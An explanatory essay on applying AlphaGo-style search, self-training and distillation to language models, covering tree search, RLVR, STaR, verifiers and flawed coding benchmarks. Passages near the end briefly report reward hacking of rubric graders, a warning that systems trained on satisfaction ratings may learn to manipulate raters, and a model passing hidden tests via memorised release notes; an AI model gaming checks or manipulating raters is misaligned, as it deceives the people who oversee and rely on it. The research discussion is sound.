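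A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has that many choices for every token it writes, so a passage of only 34 tokens can take 10¹⁷⁰ forms, which is Hassabis's figure for the number of positions in Go. Nearly all of these passages are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability. Programs therefore sample a few continuations from the model and search only among those, as AlphaProof does with tactics, which means the search can't find anything the model doesn't propose.

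Text also has no natural moves, since a single token is too small to judge and a whole answer leaves nothing to search. *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research*, a set of notes on Jang's interview, observes that the meaningful unit may be a plan, a step in a proof or a call to a tool. In practice researchers impose a unit, as in *DeepSearch* (2025), which cuts the text every 256 tokens, giving at most 64 steps in an answer of 16,384 tokens. In its experiments with pieces of 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer pieces left fewer branches, which made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

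The search formula also counts visits, but these counts are much less informative in text, where differently worded branches can repeat the same idea. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real search on an algebra problem. The search had visited one branch eight times. One new branch used the same substitution in different words and reached the same quadratic equation, while another used a different identity. The formula gave both new branches the same exploration bonus because each had been visited only once, although the first repeated the idea from the branch visited eight times.

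Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified one-step problem where every inferior idea comes in m equivalent wordings, a search that counts each wording separately eventually loses m times as much reward as one that pools the counts. They then replaced the visit count with an estimate of how familiar each passage is, computed from the network's internal representations. On five mathematics competitions, the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 62.1% with ordinary tree search to 66.5%, and that of a model with 7 billion rose from 27.8% to 32.8%.

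### Unreliable values for unfinished answers

Search also requires an estimate of how promising a partial answer is. AlphaGo Zero's value network learned to judge Go positions from millions of games in which similar kinds of position recurred. A partial solution to a mathematics problem is harder to judge, because a correct start can fail to lead to a solution and a flawed one can still produce the right answer.

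Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, show what can happen when a search of this kind gets more computation. They treated each line of a solution as a move and trained a value network on up to 51 sampled solutions per problem. They then ran AlphaZero's search with Llama2-7B, an older model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Game24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24.

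| Method | GSM8K | Game24 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 complete answers, chosen by the value network | 53.4% | 54.1% |
| AlphaZero's search, medium budget | 56.7% | 84.3% |
| AlphaZero's search, large budget | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Search with sequential halving, large budget | 58.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, AlphaZero's search became less accurate as its budget grew, and ended up only as accurate as picking the best of 32 answers while using about five times as many tokens. It had used most of its simulations on a few candidates. Ugadiarov and colleagues replaced its selection rule with the Gumbel method, which Danihelka and colleagues had developed for small budgets, and *sequential halving*. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, the program gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half, gives the remaining four two each and drops half again, then gives the last two four each.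 With these changes, accuracy rose with the budget. In a separate test, removing the halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

Tree search helped far more on Game24, probably because one bad early step there can make the target unreachable, and dropping that step avoids wasting effort on the steps that follow. The repaired rule still depends on accurate estimates from the value network.

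Zhang and colleagues had no checker when they tested their models, so their search scored each finished answer by whether it agreed with the majority so far. This method can reward a wrong answer if most of the answers are wrong. Ordinary tree search lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 30.5% to 27.4% before reinforcement learning, but raised it from 52.0% to 59.7% afterward. The model's lower starting score doesn't fully explain the drop, because search raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from only 10.0% to 12.4%.

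### DeepSeek's failed attempt and rStar-Math

DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaGo's full training loop, a form of expert iteration, to text. It prompted a language model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and used a tree search, guided by a pre-trained value model, to look for answers. It then trained both models on the questions and the answers found, and repeated the cycle.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for the failure. There was so much possible text to search that the engineers had to limit how far the search could extend each point in the tree, and it could then get stuck on a mediocre line. The search also relied on a value model to guide every step, but training one to judge individual steps well was hard, so the next round had little to build on. DeepSeek concluded that tree search can improve answers when it has a good value model from the start, but that using a model's own searches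 to improve it repeatedly remains difficult. It also cautioned that its failures don't prove these methods unworkable.

One proposed explanation is that DeepSeek used UCT, an older search formula that ignores the network's probabilities, instead of AlphaGo Zero's PUCT. But Ugadiarov and colleagues used PUCT, and their search still got worse with more computation, so the formula is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

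*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research Asia project, made a similar loop work for mathematics. It started with small models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 747,000 problems with known answers. Over four rounds, tree search produced solutions, and training on them produced a better model for the next search.

Guan and colleagues dealt with both of DeepSeek's problems. Their model wrote each reasoning step together with Python code, and a program ran the code and discarded any step whose code failed. Code that runs can still be wrong, but the test removes some bad steps with little computation. In the first two rounds, the search had no learned scoring model and scored each step by how often it led to the known answer. From the third round, a *preference model* guided the search. It was trained only to rank steps, using the two best and the two worst from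 the same point in a solution. Guan and colleagues argue that the search can reliably separate good steps from bad ones even when its exact scores are too noisy to learn.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, one model with 7 billion parameters originally scored 58.8% without search. After further training, it scored 89.4% with eight search attempts per problem and only slightly more, 90.0%, with 64. The gain over the original model therefore combines the effects of better training and search at test time.

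rStar-Math solved 53.3% of the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained on the reasoning of the far larger R1, solved 55.5% in single attempts without search. rStar-Math improved without a larger teacher, which is closer to what AlphaGo Zero did. But its method needs known answers for training and steps that a computer can run, and few subjects outside mathematics and programming offer both.

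### Distilling the search into the model

If tree search finds better answers, training should pass some of the improvement on to the model, as it did in Go. Tambde (2026), in *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given integers to reach a target number. According to *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, a Korean summary of Tambde's blog post, the model solved 3.1% of the puzzles before reinforcement learning and 11.3% after training on the results of tree search, without searching when tested. Training on the best of several complete answers reached 7.7%, and CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't use tree search, reached 8.4%.

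Tambde first tried GSM8K, where tree search made little difference, and switched to Countdown because it rewards trying combinations. Tambde acknowledges that tree search uses more computing per training example than sampling does. The result shows that distilling from tree search can work on a suitable puzzle, but not that it's the best use of the computing.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that training with tree search gives a model only a small fraction of the gain it gets from using search at test time. Their model with 4 billion parameters scored 52.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and adding tree search at test time raised this by 7.7 points. Training with tree search and testing without it raised the score by 1.3 points, to 53.3%. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the corresponding gains were 5.9 and 0.7 points.

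*DeepSearch* also uses tree search during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a course page from the education site DAIR.AI, the DeepSearch model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks, 1.25 points more than an earlier model of the same size.

Molfetta and colleagues applied search to board games instead of text. Their search programs ran 50 simulations for each position, and a game program replayed the preferred move, at most one alternative and a likely reply, so that the written reasoning contained only consequences that the moves actually had. This method keeps the exact rules and natural moves of board games, and relies on the language model applying what it learns there to other subjects.

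### What more computing can reach

*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* points out that a program that searches a game tree can keep improving without limit by using more compute, but each method of improving a language model this way has its own limit. In its analysis, a model that samples n answers, keeps the best and trains on it becomes about as good as a group of n copies of itself.

| Method | What it approaches as computing grows | When it beats one quick answer |
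|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Go | Perfect play | When the values are accurate enough or the search is long enough |
| Longer chain of thought | Nothing guaranteed | When training has taught the model to find and correct its errors |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer | When that answer is right but the model doesn't always give it |
| Many attempts and a perfect checker | A right answer, if the model can ever produce one | Whenever single attempts sometimes fail and sometimes succeed |
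| Tree search on text with a learned value | The answer that the value model rates highest among those the model proposes | When the value model's judgement of steps is better than the model's own choice of them |
| Parallel agents | Depends on how the system combines their work | When the task divides cleanly or a checker can choose among results |

Voting among a model's sampled answers only averages out noise, because it returns the answer the model already tends to give. A checker adds information the model lacked by showing which of its answers is right. Tree search on text can be closer to either, depending on whether its values come from real checks, as in the first rounds of rStar-Math, or from another model's estimates.

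### How the gains compare with Go

The gain from extra computing is easiest to see when the model stays the same and only the computing spent on each answer changes.

| Model and test | Less computing | More computing |
|---|---|---|
| R1, 2024 AIME | 79.8% with one attempt | 86.7% with a majority vote |
| DeepSeek's model with 7 billion parameters, 2024 AIME | 55.5% with one attempt | 83.3% with a vote over 64 |
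| Llama2-7B with sequential halving, GSM8K | 55.1% with 500 to 2,000 tokens | 58.4% with 16,000 to 18,000 tokens |
| rStar-Math with 7 billion parameters, MATH | 89.4% with 8 search attempts | 90.0% with 64 search attempts |

In Go, search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's raw network. One could try to compare this with R1's improvement from 79.8% to 86.7% by treating each question as an opponent that the model beats or loses to. By the Elo formula, R1's improvement would then be about 87 points, which makes the gain from search in Go look about 25 times as large.

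That number means little, because a test score mixes questions of very different difficulty. A model that always solves half the questions and can never solve the rest scores 50% with any amount of computing. The formula would show no gain from extra thinking, even if the thinking made the model more reliable on harder variants of the questions it can solve. The score also can't rise above 100%, while a Go program can always face a stronger opponent.

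Small advantages also add up over a game of Go. Each player makes about 100 decisions, and AlphaGo Zero's search improves them one by one, against an opponent that can exploit every mistake. A slightly better choice on each move can therefore make a win almost certain. An answer to a mathematics problem receives a single verdict, so a correct answer reached by a better route scores the same as any other correct answer.

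## Training a language model on its own best answers

A vote or a tree search improves the answer to one question but does not change the model. AlphaGo Zero retains the gains from search by training its network on the search results. Developers of language models retain similar gains by training the models on answers that passed a check.

### STaR and the filter on right answers

The simplest version predates reasoning models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and questions that had known answers but no worked solutions. They showed the model about ten worked examples, had it write out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and discarded every attempt that ended in a wrong answer. Then they *fine-tuned* the model on the rest, which means training an already trained model a little further, and had the improved model attempt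 the questions again. To avoid overfitting, they restarted the fine-tuning from the original GPT-J in each round, using the latest collection of reasoning. They stopped when the scores stopped rising.

With this method, GPT-J reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, the same model scored 60.0% and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On addition problems with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, having started with fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right.

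Zelikman and colleagues based their method on expert iteration, but their expert is only the model plus a filter that keeps correct answers, with no search or value network. Failed attempts add nothing to the training data, so the loop stops once there are no new questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. AlphaGo Zero doesn't have this problem because its search also corrects moves in lost games. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by giving the model the answer to a question it had failed, asking for reasoning that led to that answer, and training on the reasoning as if the model had received no hint.

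Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a fraction s of its attempts. Filtering removes the wrong attempts and scales up the probabilities of the right ones by 1/s, so a model that learned this target perfectly would always answer that question correctly after one round. If s is zero, filtering leaves nothing to train on. Each question therefore has two fixed points, always right and never right, and the number of attempts affects which one a hard question reaches. With 16 attempts, a question the model solves 1% of the time yields at least one success 15% of the time, and one it solves 0.1% of the time does so less than 2% of the time.

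The filter also checks only the answer. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a random guess has a one in five chance of passing, whatever reasoning comes before it.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learns from failures too

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same signal in smaller steps and lets wrong answers count against the model. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step. It then scores each answer against the other 15 to the same question:

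A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer when its A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Two other terms stop the model from changing too fast. One limits how far a single step can move it from the version that wrote the answers, and the other penalises distance from a reference copy that DeepSeek renewed every 400 steps.

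R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. That is close to the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

R1 went through more stages. DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and applied reinforcement learning. According to an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the resulting model then generated many candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the best, mixed them with other data to make about 800,000 samples, and fine-tuned on the mixture. DeepSeek then ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

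The fine-tuning stage applies STaR's filter at a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that over this stage the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, and its rating on Codeforces, a programming competition site, rose from 1,687 to 1,746. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 95.9% to 95.4%. The gains can't all be attributed to training on the model's own answers, because DeepSeek had mixed in other data.

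### One bit for a thousand tokens

Leaving out the limits on step size, the two training rules look much alike. AlphaGo Zero's loss for its policy, at each move, is

−Σ π(a) log p(a)

and the loss for one answer in RLVR, whose tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on, is

−A · Σ log p(yₜ)

The difference is that π changes from move to move, while the same A multiplies every token of the answer.

If each search in a 200-move Go game gave the network only its top move, that choice among 362 options could carry up to 8.5 bits, or 1,700 bits over the game. Most of those bits are redundant for a good network, which already assigns high probability to many of the moves. In the earlier three-move example, the network proposed probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the search returned 0.25, 0.75 and 0, a correction of about 0.68 bits. Two hundred corrections of that size would total about 135 bits.

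Each answer gets a single verdict of success or failure, which provides at most one bit of information whatever the answer's length. It provides a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. The average is 0.72 bits for a model that succeeds 20% of the time and 0.08 bits for one that succeeds 1% of the time. For a 1,000-token answer, this is at most a thousandth of a bit per token, compared with 0.68 bits per move in the Go example.

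The same example shows how the shortage affects learning. Here A, B and C are three ways to continue a solution, which lead to a right answer 55%, 75% and 40% of the time (the values from the Go example, converted to chances of winning). The search in Go needed eight simulations to find that B was best, and the update then favoured B. A language model under RLVR tries one continuation per attempt. In a third of all attempts it chooses A and succeeds, and the update makes A more likely, although A is worse than B. Averaged over many attempts, the updates do favour B. If training measures each result against the average success rate, every success through A raises A's score by 0.16, while the average update over all attempts lowers it by only 0.03. The model therefore needs many attempts before this average effect outweighs the noise.

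In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, criticized reinforcement learning as sucking supervision through a straw. He said this because a model may work on a problem for a long time and then receive one number, which training applies to everything it wrote, including the wrong turns.

The bit count measures only the information that the check adds. A pretrained model already assigns some probability to sound mathematical arguments and to many kinds of unsound ones, and a modest number of verdicts may be enough to shift it toward the sound ones. A Go network that starts from random play has no such prior knowledge, so it needs far more feedback.

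### Turning the verdict into a target for every token

Several methods from 2026 try to get more training signal from each verdict on an answer by having the model itself work out what the verdict implies for each token. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, SD-Zero, which needs no stronger teacher and no worked solutions.

In the first phase, the model answers a question and the answer is checked. If the answer is wrong, the model is told so and prompted to start over, and if it is right, the model is prompted to rephrase it. From these exchanges, He and colleagues kept about 6,000 in which the second attempt was right and trained the model on them, so that it became better at revising.

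In the second phase, a frozen copy of this model acts as the *reviser*. The student writes an answer, and the reviser receives the question, the whole answer and the verdict. The reviser's probabilities for each token of the answer therefore reflect information the student didn't have when writing it. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the reviser's at every token, much as AlphaGo Zero's network moves toward the search's probabilities at every move. In wrong answers, the two sets of probabilities differ mostly at a few tokens. In one example, training lowered the probabilities of tokens in a faulty symmetry argument and raised those of tokens in a correct solution with coordinates.

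He et al. compared SD-Zero with four other methods on eight mathematics and programming tests, allowing each method the same number of generated answers.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions written by R1 | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| Self-distillation with worked solutions as hints | 51.2% | 43.4% |
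| Reinforcement learning (a variant of GRPO) | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own right answers | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| SD-Zero, first phase only | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| SD-Zero, both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

Most of the gain came from the first phase, where the only token-level targets come from the text of successful revisions. The second phase added 2.7 points for one model and 1.2 for the other, and roughly halved the length of the answers. The comparison was limited to one pass through the data, and He and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO might do better with more passes.

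After the second phase levelled off, they replaced the frozen reviser with the improved student and continued training, much as AlphaGo Zero uses its improved network in the next round of search. Accuracy on one set of competition problems rose by at least 3 more points, with no sign of levelling off when the experiment ended.

The extra targets come from the model's own knowledge, not from exact rules as in Go, and the check still supplies only one bit. If the reviser identifies the wrong step as the error, nothing outside the model corrects it. SD-Zero was tested only on models that give fairly short answers. In a long reasoning trace, a false start may be useful exploration rather than a mistake. When He and colleagues applied a related method to a model with long reasoning switched on, its scores in competition mathematics fell. SD-Zero therefore hasn't yet answered Karpathy's complaint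 for answers of tens of thousands of tokens, where the complaint applies most.

### Copying another model's reasoning

A model can also learn from reasoning that a stronger model generated. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, on about 800,000 samples from R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems in single attempts, about three times GPT-4o's score.

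DeepSeek then tested whether a model of moderate size could do as well through reinforcement learning alone as by imitating R1. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and compared it with a model of the same size that had been trained to imitate R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Copying R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 47.0% | 72.6% |
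| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

A teacher's reasoning trace gives the student a target at every token instead of one bit of feedback per attempt, and learning from it takes far less compute than making millions of attempts. But someone has to train the teacher first. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the economical choice for small models, while going beyond what people can do may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

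### One generation's answers as the next one's lessons

In January 2025 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen described a larger loop, in which distillation links one generation of models to the next. OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 in 2024 and had since announced the stronger o3. On Gwern's account, much of the purpose of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor, so each problem that o1 solves becomes a training example for o3. If o1 spends a long time on dead ends before it reaches the right answer, the developer can cut them and keep a clean solution, which teaches the next model to reach the answer directly. The next model starts with better intuitions and thinks at length about harder problems, and its solutions train the model after that.

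Gwern supports this with Jones's results from Hex. Extra search during play improves a fixed network quickly at first, then less and less, so to keep improving, a developer has to train a better network and search with that. On this view, a company may spend most of its computing power solving problems to produce training data, and may release only small models that are cheap to run and trained to imitate its best ones.

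In distillation, the student can be larger than its teacher, although the term suggests a smaller one. Expert iteration works with any network that can take in the positions and learn the targets. DeepMind could have trained a new, bigger network in each round of AlphaGo Zero, but continuing with the old one took less computation. A larger network can learn things the smaller one lacked the capacity to store, and one trained from scratch can avoid mistakes that had become fixed in its predecessor. OpenAI changed the design of its program for the video game Dota 2 several times during training without starting over each time. If developers enlarge reasoning models between rounds, each generation gains from both better data and greater size, and outsiders who see only the results can't tell how much each contributed.

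OpenAI hasn't published how it trained o3, so the account of its training is an outsider's inference. *DeepSeek-R1* documents some parts of that account, since R1 trained on its own selected answers and smaller models trained on R1's. The paper doesn't report a larger model learning from a smaller one.

The main objection is that a language model's answers are harder to score than games of Go. The rules of Go determine the result of every game, but a developer needs problems with known answers to tell which of o1's answers are right, and people have written fewer of the hard ones. The filter also lets through right answers with wrong reasoning, which the next generation would then copy. Gwern shared some of this doubt and expected the method to level off in fields without anything like Go's rules.

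### Whether the loop creates ability

Each of these methods makes right answers more frequent. AlphaGo Zero also found moves that no human player had found. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR does anything comparable. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If RLVR gives a model new abilities, the trained model should still outperform the original when both get hundreds of attempts.

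They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems, and other models on programming and on geometry with diagrams. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics set, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results over one training run, on problems held back from training.

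| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not. Researchers call this *sharpening*, because training concentrates the model on solutions it could already produce. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy R1's reasoning beat its own base model at every k (the number of attempts per problem), so its new ability came from R1.

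The table also shows that the base model would solve 69.1% of the problems with 256 attempts at each and a perfect checker. The distillation step raised its single-attempt score from 10.2% to 28.3%, less than a third of the way to 69.1%.

Counting a problem as solved if any of hundreds of attempts is correct rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases, and the trained model in four of six. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests, so guessing can't explain the whole result.

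The measure is harder to interpret as a limit on what reinforcement learning can do. A Go network that plays at random gives every legal move some probability, so it could play perfectly if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. In that sense, AlphaGo Zero's training also only raised the probability of moves the network could already play. Its loop was powerful because each round made rare good moves common, and the next round could build on them. The useful test is whether long training produces solutions that the base model wouldn't find in any practical number of attempts.

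In some experiments, language models have learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems that their base models could not. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of constructed puzzles on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model found no full solution to any problem in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all 100 test problems. The stages were presumably necessary because a model that never succeeds learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. The paper also cites ProRL, which used many more training steps and more varied tasks, and extended what a model could solve on puzzles that its base model handled badly.

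*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a model's own right answers, as in STaR, in a setting small enough to inspect. The model could solve the 80 test problems within the allowed budget only by taking shortcuts. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts. Fine-tuning improved faster at first, but reinforcement learning later overtook it and led by the most on the harder problems. A shortcut can be a valid compressed method or an illegal step that happens to give the right answer, so the success rate alone isn't enough to conclude that the model has found a better strategy.

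On ordinary mathematics and science, later work mostly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right after it. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The study also found that short training mostly taught the model to format its answers, but that 2,000 more steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the grading ignored format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that on 30 problems with 64 attempts each, the base model solved 20 and the trained model 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, though it had not tried ProRL's recipe.

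*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates new knowledge from changes such as finishing an answer within the token limit. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. This criterion can overstate how much new knowledge reinforcement learning adds, because a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. Even so, the paper's subtitle summarizes the gains from training as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

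The two sets of results can both be right. The clearest new abilities appeared in constructed puzzles that were rare in the base model's training data, while the clearest sharpening of existing abilities appeared in school and competition mathematics, which is common in that data. Go is more like the puzzles, since AlphaGo Zero started with no skill.

Size may also matter. DeepSeek saw large gains from pure reinforcement learning only with models of 32 to 671 billion parameters, while the largest model in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues had 32 billion. But DeepSeek didn't publish the base model's results over many attempts, so R1's improvement could still be sharpening. The source of the base model's skill is also uncertain, because DeepSeek acknowledges that the model's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. In an earlier experiment, DeepSeek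 avoided that problem by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released before o1. After about 10,000 steps, that model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME in single attempts, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This result shows that the gains don't depend on copied reasoning traces, but not what the base model could have done with more attempts.

### When training on model output makes a model worse

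The fall from 69.1% to 63.9% in the table is a mild form of a problem that gets much worse when nothing checks the answers. If a model trains on its own samples without any selection among them, the policy-gradient update is zero on average, so the model changes only by chance.

Chance still does harm when models are trained repeatedly on their own answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. Its developer collects ten answers, trains a new model to reproduce their proportions, and repeats the process with each new model. Eventually all ten answers will be the same, and every later model will give only that answer. There is a 70% chance that it will be the wrong one. This loss of variety over generations is called *model collapse*. Rare facts and unusual phrasings are most at risk because a small sample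 easily misses them.

Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which favours the likelier answers and can speed up the loss of less likely right ones. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them. If a right answer starts at 30% and a single wrong answer has the other 70%, the right answer falls to 16% after one generation of training and to 3% after two, however many answers the developer collects.

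With a check, the share of right answers rises instead of falling. If the developer keeps only the right answers among the ten, one generation is enough to make the model always right on that question, unless all ten were wrong, which happens about 3% of the time. The check only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. One that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would raise the share of right answers from 30% to 79% in one generation and to 97% in the next, given a large sample. The check supplies the information that prevents the collapse, just as the rules of Go determine the winner of each game.

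Selecting answers with a check preserves only the qualities the check measures. A correct proof gets the same credit whether its method is common or unusual, so unusual methods can still disappear. This may partly explain why the trained models solve a narrower range of problems over many attempts. R1-Zero's reward did not measure readability, and the model wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek corrected this in R1 with readable examples and a reward for staying in one language. Developers also keep bringing in material from outside the loop. AlphaProof kept training partly on human proofs, and STaR restarted from the original model in every round, so errors in one round's weights could reach the next only through the answers the model had written.

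## Scoring answers when there is no winner

A language model can keep improving on its own output only if some check accepts its good answers more often than its bad ones. In Go, the rules provide a perfect check automatically. Most tasks people give language models have no such check, so developers rely on substitutes that are less reliable, slower or both.

### Five substitutes for a won game

| Substitute | What it checks | What it misses | Rough wait |
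|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Whether the final answer matches a known one | Bad reasoning, and right answers in an unexpected form | Under a second |
| Unit tests | Whether a program behaves correctly on chosen inputs | Whatever the tests don't try | Seconds to minutes |
| Model grader with a rubric | Whether a response meets each item on a list | Qualities that aren't on the list | Seconds |
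| Human judgement | Whether a knowledgeable person finds the work good | Faults that the person can't see | Minutes to days |
| Real-world result | Whether the work achieved its purpose | Which decision caused the result | Days to years |

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a known one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the errors these programs make. On mathematics, at most 1% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are wrong, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. The cause is often trivial, as when a checker that compares text treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Four setups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the known one.

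Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. They more often err by accepting wrong programs than by rejecting correct ones. When researchers gave HumanEval, a popular set of programming exercises, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success fell by up to 28.9%. Even a proof checker such as Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

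For open-ended questions, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and have a second language model judge whether an answer meets each one. Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for recommending fluids and 2 for warning against aspirin. An answer that says when to see a doctor and warns against aspirin earns 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with a panel of three leading models. The cheap grader GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones, while the stronger GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. In the experiments of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a better grader cost 20 times as much as a cheap one, too much to use on every answer in training.

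Human graders can notice faults that are not on any list, but they disagree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three panel models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agreed with one another in published studies. Some work is also too large for one person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples.

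Real-world results avoid that problem but take a long time to arrive. In an example from the same paper, a planner learning which transit designs serve a city well might get each new result after ten years. At that rate, the 196 or so iterations in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would have taken almost 2,000 years. A faster option is to train on a measure that usually goes along with the slow result, such as users' reported satisfaction, but Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained hard on satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them.

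### Flawed tests in two coding benchmarks

Unit tests are among the better substitutes for a winner, but two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show how much can still go wrong with them. Both cover benchmarks built from real open-source projects, in which the model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and must change the code. Hidden tests, mostly written by the project's developers for the original fix, then determine whether it succeeded.

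OpenAI built one of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 to remove unfair tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, the ones that its model o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit is sound.

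In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed, even if it worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. In one of these, the original fix repaired three faults and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

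Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the model recalled the software's release notes in its reasoning trace, including the name of a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI concluded that rising scores partly measured how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

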